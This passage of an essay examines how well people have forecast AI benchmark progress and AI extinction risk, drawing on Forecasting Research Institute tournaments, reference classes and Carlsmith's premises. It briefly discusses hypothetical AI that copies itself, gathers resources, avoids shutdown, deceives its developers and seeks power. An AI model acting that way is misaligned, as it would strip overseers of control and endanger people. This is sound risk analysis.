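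Most questions in the 2011–2015 tournament probably resembled the stable, noisy system. Governments rarely fell within three months, and most news about them was weak evidence that they would. If people tend to overreact in such settings, smaller updates correct a common mistake. AI since 2021 looks more like the unstable, precise system. Progress has been fast, and a published test score is usually a clearer signal than a rumour about a cabinet. People tend to underreact in this kind of setting, and advice to update in small steps makes that mistake worse.

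The comparison is imperfect because Massey and Wu told their students how likely a switch was, whereas forecasters in 2022 had to work out whether AI had entered a faster period. Nobody has shown that the superforecasters in the tournament suffered from system neglect, and some of their low forecasts may have been reasonable given what they knew.

The two mistakes also do different amounts of harm. Kremer, Moritz and Siemsen (2011), in *Demand Forecasting Behavior*, found the same pattern when people predicted a series of numbers, and found that the resulting biases did more harm in stable settings than in unstable ones. So forecasters who can't tell which kind of setting they are in have some reason to keep their updates small.

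### Forecasts made in 2025 and 2026

Forecasts for 2025 were much more accurate. In *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, the research organisation Epoch AI compared the median forecasts from a survey with the year's best results on five tests. The median was about right on RE-Bench (AI research tasks) and FrontierMath (very hard mathematics), and fairly close on OSWorld (using a computer) and SWE-bench Verified (fixing software bugs). But it was 20 percentage points too low on Cybench (hacking challenges).

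A few dozen people had explained their Cybench forecasts. Epoch's reviewer guesses that one main reason for the error was that people pointed to how hard they expected the test to be instead of extrapolating the existing trend. This is only one reader's impression, but evidence about the written reasons behind a mistaken AI forecast is rare. Arguing that a test looks hard without referring to past scores is an inside view, so the error seems to have come partly from using past scores too little.

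The Forecasting Research Institute now collects such forecasts through monthly surveys of computer scientists, economists, other experts, superforecasters and the general public, as described in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025). The panel's experts still seem too cautious about test scores. The institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development* notes that recent results suggest the median expert is substantially underestimating progress.

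One of the panel's questions was when AI systems would beat the forecasts that superforecasters made in 2024, which ForecastBench uses as a standard. The question has already been partly answered. According to Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench*, the median superforecaster expected AI to beat that standard by 2028, the median expert by 2030 and the median member of the public by 2033. Superforecasters were the most optimistic about AI on this question, the opposite of their position in 2022.

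Even the panel expected slower progress than the trend implied. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future* had reported a Brier score of 0.101 for the best model, compared with 0.081 for superforecasters. The models were improving by about 0.016 a year, and a linear projection had them matching superforecasters in late 2026, with a 95% interval from December 2025 to January 2028. Later in 2026, the institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* found the two about equal, but did not show that AI was ahead. The linear projection was fairly accurate. The panel's forecasts aren't yet wrong, because they were about AI beating superforecasters rather than matching them.

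Good Judgment, a company that employs superforecasters, disputes the result. Its paper *Not So Fast* reports that language models haven't matched superforecasters in its work for clients, though it admits the sample is small. It also cites Metaculus contests in which professionals led "by a large margin". That margin has since almost disappeared. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that a team of ten professionals beat the ten best bots by an average of 0.26 points per question, far too little to be statistically significant. The lead had been 20 points in the second quarter of 2025 and 1.25 points in spring 2026.

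The panel's long-range forecasts are harder to judge. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* asked about artificial general intelligence (AGI), defined as a system that outperforms the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most panelists will agree AGI exists before 2100. If it arrives by then, the median expert expects it in 2050 and the median superforecaster in 2047.

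This is a second case in which superforecasters expected faster progress than experts did, here by three years. Both the experts and the questions differ from those in the earlier tournament, so the result doesn't show that superforecasters learned from their mistakes in 2022. The panel began repeating its own questions only in this survey, and the first it repeated concerned AI's effect on society by 2040. The panel therefore provides very little evidence so far of how much forecasts change as AI progresses, and the repeated forecasts can't be scored until 2040.

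The 2022 tournament will provide an earlier test, with a question on whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm by 2030 that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and domain experts 9%. The experts' forecast has the better expected Brier score if the true chance was above 5%, but a single outcome won't show whether it was that high. The experts will score better by 0.15 if Bostrom affirms that AGI exists by then, and the superforecasters will score better by only 0.008 if he doesn't.

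People who expected AI to progress quickly also made mistakes. *AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues published in April 2025, describes how AI companies might use their own systems to speed up AI research. Kokotajlo's group later graded the scenario's predictions for 2025 and found that measurable progress had run at roughly two thirds of the pace they had expected. At that pace, a milestone the scenario placed 12 months away would take about 18. This error is smaller than expecting an olympiad gold in 2035, but the comparison favors the scenario because these predictions covered less than a year. The scenario's results also show that detailed reasoning about a new mechanism can produce forecasts that are too high even when progress is fast.

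### Choosing which past to extend

Many of these errors seem to come from choosing a poor base rate rather than from relying on one. Extending a trend relies on the past as much as predicting no change does. The Cybench forecasts and the ForecastBench result support extending the trend, and the success of the simple extrapolation rule in the 2022 tournament supports it less directly.

But trend lines can fail too. *The AI Risk Spectrum* cites ARC-AGI-1, a set of visual puzzles on which scores rose from 0% for GPT-3 in 2020 to only 5% for GPT-4o in 2024. A straight line through those scores reaches 7.5% in 2026. That year ARC Prize, the organisation that runs the test, verified a score of 98% for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. On this test, extending the trend would have been almost as wrong as predicting no change, and someone with a theory of what the next generation of models could do had an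 advantage.

A wider reference class might have helped. A forecaster could have asked what usually happens to tests designed to be too hard for current systems, rather than how fast scores on one test had risen. On the hardest tier of FrontierMath, for example, the best score rose from about 5% in July 2025 to 97.6% in September 2026, although Epoch corrected the set of problems in between. If most such tests go from near zero to near perfect within a few years, a low score is a poor reason to expect that scores will stay low. As with past warnings, a fair count would have to include less memorable cases, such as tests on which progress stalled and tests that researchers stopped using before anyone found out whether scores would rise.

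Forecasters who extrapolate have to choose how much of the past to include. The panel's 2026 survey also asked about a measure from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. METR estimates the length of task that a model completes with a 50% success rate, measured by how long the task would take a skilled person. In *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026), METR put this at 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, and found that the measure had doubled about every 196 days since 2019 but every 89 days since 2024. Starting from 320 minutes, a further year of growth would bring it to about 19 hours at the rate since 2019, or about 92 hours at the rate since 2024.

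Which record a forecaster prefers will depend on whether they distrust sudden changes, which favors the longer one, or think AI has entered a new period, which favors the shorter. The outcome may not show which choice was right, because both forecasts exceed 16 hours, the level above which METR considers measurements with its current tasks unreliable.

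## Forecasts of human extinction from AI

The people who forecast AI test scores in the 2022 tournament also gave the probability that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues report in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* that the median superforecaster said 0.38% and the median AI expert said 3%. For an AI-caused catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity within five years, the medians were 2.13% and 12%.

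The experts' median probability was 5.6 times the superforecasters' for an AI catastrophe and 7.9 times for extinction. The two groups disagreed mostly about whether AI would ever cause a catastrophe, and only a little about whether anyone would survive one.

The experts also disagreed widely among themselves. A quarter of them gave extinction a probability of 0.25% or less, below the median superforecaster's estimate, and another quarter gave it 12% or more. These figures appear in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, a critique by the computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor.

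Knowledge of AI may explain less of the disagreement between experts and superforecasters than those labels suggest. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*, participants who gave high probabilities for AI also tended to give high ones for engineered diseases and nuclear war. A more general view, such as how dangerous they think the world is, seems to have influenced their forecasts. The groups also came from different social circles. About 42% of the experts had attended a meetup of the effective altruism movement, where worry about AI is common, compared with 9% of the superforecasters.

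The superforecasters' estimates were low partly because they expected AI to progress slowly. In a survey after the tournament, their median rose from 0.225% to 1% when they were asked to assume that AGI would arrive by 2070. The experts' median rose from 2% to 6%. The superforecasters still thought extinction unlikely under that assumption, so the two groups must disagree about more than when AGI will arrive.

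Estimates this small may also depend on how the question is asked. When the institute asked members of the public for odds ("1 in how many?") instead of percentages, and gave different examples, their median estimate fell from 5% to about 1 in 15 million. One of the institute's employees expects a weaker effect on tournament participants, because the experts already had views and superforecasters are used to probabilities. That is plausible, but even a small fraction of this effect would be larger than the gap between experts and superforecasters.

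### Paying people to predict one another

For questions beyond 2030, the organisers used reciprocal scoring, the substitute for accuracy described earlier. They paid the most to participants who most closely predicted the median forecasts of the superforecasters and the experts. The hope is that participants can best predict what other careful people will forecast by working out the truth themselves.

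Within both groups, the participants who best predicted other participants' forecasts gave lower probabilities of extinction. If skill at predicting people's forecasts correlates with skill at predicting events, this is evidence for the lower probabilities. But the same pattern could appear even if nobody knew anything about AI.

Suppose one participant puts extinction at 0.5%, another puts it at 20%, and both assume that everyone agrees with them. The first misses the superforecasters' median by 0.12 percentage points and the experts' by 2.5, while the second misses them by about 20 and 17. The first participant gets a much better score just for holding a more common opinion.

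Two results suggest that something like this happened. Karger and colleagues found that strong proponents of AI risk overestimated other people's long-range forecasts of it. Superforecasters were better than experts at predicting other people's forecasts, but only because they better predicted those of other superforecasters, with whom many had spent years discussing forecasts. The two groups predicted the experts' forecasts about equally well.

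Narayanan and Kapoor accept that reciprocal scoring worked about as well as ordinary scoring when researchers tested it on the effects of COVID-19 policies. They doubt that this result carries over to forecasts of extinction. The method works only if extra effort brings forecasters closer to the truth, which requires useful evidence, and if they have no easier way to guess what others will say. Because the institute published the 2022 medians, participants in a repeat of the tournament could just copy them.

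A forecast of opinion is also easy to mistake for a forecast of events. The institute's expert panel once predicted what share of its members would say in 2030 that AI had followed a "rapid" scenario, and the average prediction was 23%. According to a discussion of *Introducing LEAP*, the institute first reported this figure as the probability of the scenario itself, then corrected the error after readers objected.

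### Accuracy now and beliefs about 2100

Scoring the participants on questions that have resolved avoids this circularity. The Forecasting Research Institute did so for the 38 questions with known outcomes by mid-2025 and found no correlation between accuracy on these short-range questions and beliefs about long-run risk, including the probability of extinction.

We should expect this result if the habits behind those beliefs have become less useful, but also if the test was too weak to find anything. With 169 participants, a true correlation of .15 would have had only about an even chance of reaching statistical significance, and scores based on 38 questions depend a lot on luck.

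The Forecasting Research Institute compared the forecasts of the most and least concerned participants on 45 shorter-run indicators and found surprisingly high agreement. Two people who give the same forecasts get the same score whatever happens, so these questions could hardly have shown which side was right about 2100, however many people answered them.

This agreement fits the pattern mentioned earlier, in which strong proponents of AI risk gave extreme forecasts only at long range. Karger and colleagues suspect that forecasters look for confirming evidence when embarrassing feedback is far off, but a risk that rises over time would produce the same pattern. If the yearly risk of extinction is zero until 2040 and 0.5% from then on, the correct forecast is 0% by 2030 and 26% by 2100.

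Sceptics get no feedback on their long-run forecasts either, so their estimates could drift too low. A more informative test would be to ask each person which developments they expect to raise the risk, and by when. If the dates pass without those developments and the person's forecast for 2100 doesn't change, that would strengthen the case that they favour confirming evidence.

### Three reference classes and six answers

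Since short-range accuracy doesn't settle the matter, a forecaster might start with a base rate. In a follow-up project on why people disagree about AI risk, the Forecasting Research Institute found that the two sides started from different views of history. Sceptics tended to assume that the world changes slowly. Worried participants pointed out that the arrival of humans, a more intelligent species, had led to the extinction of large mammals on most continents. Another possible reference class is predictions of doom, all of which have failed so far.

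The rule of succession, used earlier for disease outbreaks, gives an estimate of 1/(*n* + 2) for technologies and predictions when none of *n* past cases ended in extinction. The calculation for species applies only if AI gains the kind of advantage over people that people had over other mammals. The table is based on an assumed 50% chance of that by 2100.

| Reference class | Narrow version | Broad version |
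|---|---|---|
| New technologies | None of 2 that might kill billions (nuclear weapons, engineered diseases): 25% | None of 1,000 inventions: 0.1% |
| Species that met a more capable one | Large mammals in the Americas, about 75% of genera lost: 38% | All mammals since 1500, about 1.5% of species lost: 0.75% |
| Predictions of doom | None of 3 with a scientific mechanism (burning atmosphere, colliders, grey goo): 20% | None of 200 prophecies: 0.5% |

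The broad version of each class gives an estimate close to the superforecasters' 0.38%, and the narrow version gives one like those of people who are very worried about AI. The numbers of inventions and prophecies are made up, and other choices would give almost any estimate in between, but this pattern doesn't depend much on the exact counts.

Choosing between the narrow and broad versions of the comparison requires an argument about what causes extinction. Large mammals breed slowly and were worth hunting, so they are a poor match for eight billion people spread over every continent. One sceptic compared people to cockroaches, which nobody has tried to hunt to extinction. A worried participant replied that humans have reshaped most of the planet's surface regardless of what other mammals might have preferred. One member of the worried group lowered their forecast after learning more about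 how often other species died out once humans arose.

Averaging the classes doesn't remove the problem. Suppose a forecaster gives 80% of the weight to a class that implies 0.5% and 20% to one that implies 30%. The ordinary average is 6.4%, nearly all of it from the second class. A geometric average, which multiplies the numbers instead of adding them, gives 1.1%. Both methods are reasonable, but their results differ by a factor of almost six.

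### Whether any class will do

Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that AI extinction has no reference class, though they call this a matter of degree. They argue that animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and deadly accidents provide no evidence about whether anyone will build a superintelligent AI or lose control of it. They contrast this with asteroids, where astronomers have seen thousands of small impacts and can use physics to work out how often large ones should happen. No comparable theory connects small AI failures with human extinction.

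Critics are right that these reference classes can't justify a precise number, but their objection applies as much to a very low forecast as to a high one. If we can learn nothing about AI from past technologies, then the fact that none of them caused human extinction is no reason to forecast a 0.1% chance that AI will.

Narayanan and Kapoor nevertheless think the published estimates are probably too high, because people who expect AI to be powerful are more likely to work on it and people who fear it are more likely to take up forecasting. They add that a track record can't be used to tell whether a forecaster exaggerates tiny risks. They consider two forecasters who know the true probability of every event, except that one never goes below 1%. They calculate that it would take about a hundred million questions with the logarithmic score, or a trillion with the Brier score, for the better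 forecaster to have a 95% chance of scoring higher.

Those totals assume that the two forecasters answer different questions. If they answered the same ones, most of the luck would cancel out. By a rough calculation, about 100,000 questions would then be enough with either score, or about 1,000 if every event had a true chance below 1%. Exaggerating small risks is therefore very hard to detect in an ordinary tournament, but the claim that it is undetectable is wrong. A tournament made up entirely of questions about unlikely events could detect it.

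Daniel Kokotajlo, who later co-wrote *AI 2027*, raised a different objection in his 2021 essay *Taboo "Outside View"*. He complained that people had stretched "outside view" far beyond reference classes, to cover extending trends, deferring to a crowd, correcting for bias and distrusting ideas that sound strange. Evidence that reference classes improve forecasts doesn't support all of these practices. He proposed dropping the term and naming the specific method used.

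His advice is useful here because a sceptic who appeals to the outside view could mean several things. One might argue that no invention has ended humanity, which relies on a reference class. Another might object that the risk sounds like science fiction, but studies of base rates can't support that objection because it doesn't use a reference class.

### Eight weeks of argument

The institute's follow-up project took place in April and May 2023. Rosenberg and colleagues recruited 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, and 11 people worried about AI, mostly safety researchers and generalists who knew the subject. They used adversarial collaboration, in which opponents work together to find out why they disagree and what evidence would change their minds. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median worried participant 31.

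Both groups forecast the probability of an "existential catastrophe" by 2100, meaning either extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years. The sceptics' median rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the worried group's fell from 25% to 20%. The debate contributed little to this small convergence. Three of the six worried participants who lowered their forecasts said they did so because governments and the public had taken AI more seriously after the release of GPT-4.

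Misunderstanding doesn't seem to explain the gap. At the end, each side could list the other's best arguments in much the same terms as the other side used. The sceptics' own reasons were mainly these:

- Many separate things would have to go wrong before 2100.
- Killing everyone is very hard, even for a system that could kill billions.
- Theoretical arguments deserve little weight without real examples.
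- An AI could have any number of goals, and few of them would require getting rid of people.
- People would notice the danger and respond, as they have with other technologies.

The sceptics were about as confident in AI progress as the worried group. They gave a median probability of 90% that AI would outperform people in more than 95% of economically relevant fields by 2100, compared with the worried group's 88%. The two groups disagreed about what would come next. The median date for AI replacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045 among the worried participants and 2450 among the sceptics.

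The researchers also asked about a wider set of bad outcomes over the next thousand years, including extinction, the loss of half the population and a collapse in human well-being. The groups nearly agreed on the risk over the whole period, which the sceptics put at 30% and the worried participants at 40%. The table breaks the risk down by period and shows each median as a rough yearly rate, assuming that none of these outcomes has happened before the period starts.

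| Period | Sceptics | Yearly rate | Worried participants | Yearly rate |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Before 2100 | 7.6% | 0.10% | 35% | 0.56% |
| 2100 to 2200 | 12% | 0.14% | 3% | 0.05% |
| 2200 to 3023 | 20% | 0.03% | 1% | 0.002% |

The sceptics' yearly estimate of extinction risk hardly changes between this century and the next, whereas the worried participants expect one dangerous period to largely settle whether AI causes extinction. The sceptics' figure for 2100 is therefore low partly because they spread the risk over a long time, as a forecaster using a steady base rate would. If the danger depends on a single transition to more capable machines, a steady rate is the wrong model, and the important question is when the transition will happen.

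### Questions that could change minds by 2030

The participants then looked for cruxes, which are questions resolving by 2030 whose answers would change their forecasts for 2100. For each one they gave the chance of a "yes" and the risk of catastrophe they would believe in after a "yes". The risk after a "no" follows from the requirement that today's forecast equal the average of the two possible later ones:

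$$P(U)=P(C)\,P(U\mid C)+P(\text{not }C)\,P(U\mid \text{not }C)$$

Here *U* is the catastrophe and *C* is a "yes" on the crux. The formula limits how much anyone can expect to change their mind. A sceptic who says 0.1% can't consistently think there is more than a 10% chance of later saying 1%. Someone with a very low forecast can therefore expect only small updates, even if they aren't stubborn.

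The table gives group medians for some of the most informative questions. Before considering them, the median forecasts were 0.1% and 25%.

| What happens by 2030 | Sceptics: chance | Sceptics: risk if it does | Worried: chance | Worried: risk if it does |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Evaluators find that AI can copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown | 1% | 1% | 25% | 25% |
| The median superforecaster puts AI extinction at 5% or more | 5% | 1% | 30% | 28% |
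| Superforecasters expect technology able to cause extinction by 2100 | 20% | 0.75% | 40% | 25% |
| AI heavily influences an election on its own initiative | 0.3% | 1% | 2% | 20% |
| Three of five named safety researchers halve their estimates | 3% | 0.1% | 20% | 6% |
| Experts agree on a theoretical solution to alignment | 5% | 0.1% | 5% | 2% |

A theoretical solution to alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the aims people intend, would cut the worried group's forecast by more than 90% but leave the median sceptic's unchanged. The median sceptic's forecast would rise tenfold if evaluators found that an AI could copy itself, gather resources and escape shutdown, though it would still be far below the worried group's.

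That question, about what METR or a similar organisation would find, did more than any other to bring the two sides together. In a typical pair, the sceptic starts at 0.2% and the worried participant at 22.9%. A "yes" would widen the gap, because the sceptic would barely move while the worried participant would rise to 30.5%. After a "no", the worried participant would fall to 19.4%. Both think "no" is more likely, so they can expect the gap to shrink by about 5%, or roughly one percentage point.

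The METR question could resolve "yes" at any time before it closes at the end of 2030 but can resolve "no" only then, so most of the convergence the pair expects would come only at the deadline. Even a "yes" might leave much of the disagreement in place, because the criteria require an evaluator to conclude that a model has all three abilities outside the laboratory, and one sceptic objected that it might have them only barely. Rosenberg and colleagues add that sceptics may picture a harmless "yes" that meets the criteria on a technicality, while worried participants picture an AI resisting a government.

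The sceptics' most informative question was whether other superforecasters would change their minds. Deferring to people with good records is sensible if they have assessed the evidence independently. But if each superforecaster waits for the others to update, the median forecast could stay low for some time after the evidence has changed. The worried group has the same problem, since its most informative question was whether well-known safety researchers would change their minds.

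The Forecasting Research Institute leaves open how far to trust one side's forecasts for 2100 if that side turns out to be mostly right about 2030. That should depend partly on why the side was right. An accurate forecast of whether AI can evade shutdown would be more informative about the risk than an accurate forecast of economic growth, which most participants in both groups thought had no bearing on the risk.

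### Multiplying the steps

Like the sceptics, some people who worry about AI consider the many things that would have to go wrong. In a well-known 2021 report, *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith broke the argument for catastrophe by 2070 into six premises and gave each a probability, assuming the earlier ones were true. The table lists his numbers beside the nearest views that Rosenberg and colleagues report from their sceptics, who were answering different questions about a later date.

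| Carlsmith's premise | Carlsmith | Sceptics in the 2023 project |
|---|---:|---|
| It becomes possible and affordable to build AI that plans and acts strategically | 65% | 90% for powerful AI by 2100 |
| People have strong incentives to build and use it | 80% | About 20% that powerful AI exists but isn't widely used |
| Safe versions are much harder to build than unsafe but attractive ones | 40% | Training on human data would probably instil human values |
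| Some systems seek power in ways that do great damage | 65% | Possible, but not shown to be likely |
| The damage grows until humanity has lost control for good | 40% | People or other AI systems would probably stop it |
| That loss of control is an existential catastrophe | 95% | Some participants didn't think AI taking over as the main force had to be bad |

Multiplying Carlsmith's six probabilities gives about 5%. The sceptics could accept his first premise, and perhaps his second, and still reach a far lower estimate, because they doubt that the systems would have dangerous aims and that people would be unable to stop them.

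Modest differences on each premise can produce an enormous difference in the overall probability. If six premises are equally likely, each needs a probability of about 33% to give the sceptics' 0.12%, and about 76% to give the worried group's 20%. Two people could find each other's view of every premise fairly reasonable and still disagree about the overall probability by a factor of more than 160.

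Multiplying the probabilities of successive steps gives the right total only if each probability assumes that the earlier steps have happened, and people often forget this. Suppose two steps each look 50% likely on their own, but the second is 90% likely once the first has happened. The chance of both is 45%, rather than the 25% that comes from multiplying the two standalone figures. Similarly, if a powerful AI system has already deceived its developers, later safeguards are more likely to fail, so a forecaster who judges each safeguard by how well it works today will underestimate the risk of extinction.

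Splitting an argument into more steps can also lower the overall probability, because few people are willing to assign 99% to a step. Six steps at 80% each give 26%, but ten give 11%. If the four extra steps were nearly certain, 11% is too low just because of how the forecaster divided the argument.

The worried participants also reversed the argument. One wrote that "non-extinction looks conjunctive", meaning that many things have to go right for humanity to survive. If 20 developers each have an independent 98% chance of keeping their systems under control, and one failure is enough for disaster, the chance that all of them succeed is 0.98²⁰, or about 67%, which leaves a 33% chance of disaster.

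Neither calculation is a fallacy, but a forecaster who makes only one of them is likely to be misled. Forecasters can check their estimates by working out the chances of disaster and survival separately, since the two should add up to 100%. A forecaster who gives six dangerous steps 60% each gets about 5% for disaster. If the same person accepts the 67% chance of survival above, the total is only 72%, so at least one of the lists needs revising. A flaw in either argument would also move an extreme estimate towards what the forecaster would believe without that argument.

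### The four habits in this dispute

The sceptics expect AI to overtake people in most fields this century, but part of their case still relies on the status quo. They expect human control to continue because societies adapt slowly, keep old systems running and react to danger. Tournaments on political events offer some support for expecting institutions to last a few months longer. The forecasts of borders and nuclear weapons over 25 years offer much less, and none of these studies included an opponent that could plan.

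Forecasters on both sides use reference classes, so the habit doesn't favour either. It works well on short-range questions because forecasters can usually find a class that gives roughly the right number, and because frequent scoring exposes those who choose badly. Neither condition holds for extinction. The advice to compare several classes still applies, and following it should make a forecaster less confident in an estimate of either 0.1% or 75%.

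Nobody in the project gave a preference for small updates as a reason for their forecast, though most made only small updates. That may have been reasonable, since they heard many arguments over the eight weeks but saw few relevant events. The conditional forecasts are more revealing, because the median sceptic was prepared to raise their estimate of the risk tenfold after a single alarming evaluation. It is uncertain whether sceptics would really do so, since a large update is easier to promise than to make. The superforecasters who tracked COVID-19 cases updated too slowly even with new numbers every day.

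Of the four habits, distrust of novel mechanisms influences these forecasts most, yet it has the least independent support. The sceptics said they gave little weight to long theoretical arguments without real examples, while the worried participants were more willing to rely on such arguments. The researchers who coded the 2011–2015 rationales did not code for this habit, and the physicists' warnings are too few and too selectively remembered to provide a success rate. The Forecasting Research Institute lists as a question for future research whether people who trust theoretical arguments forecast better or worse than people who don't.
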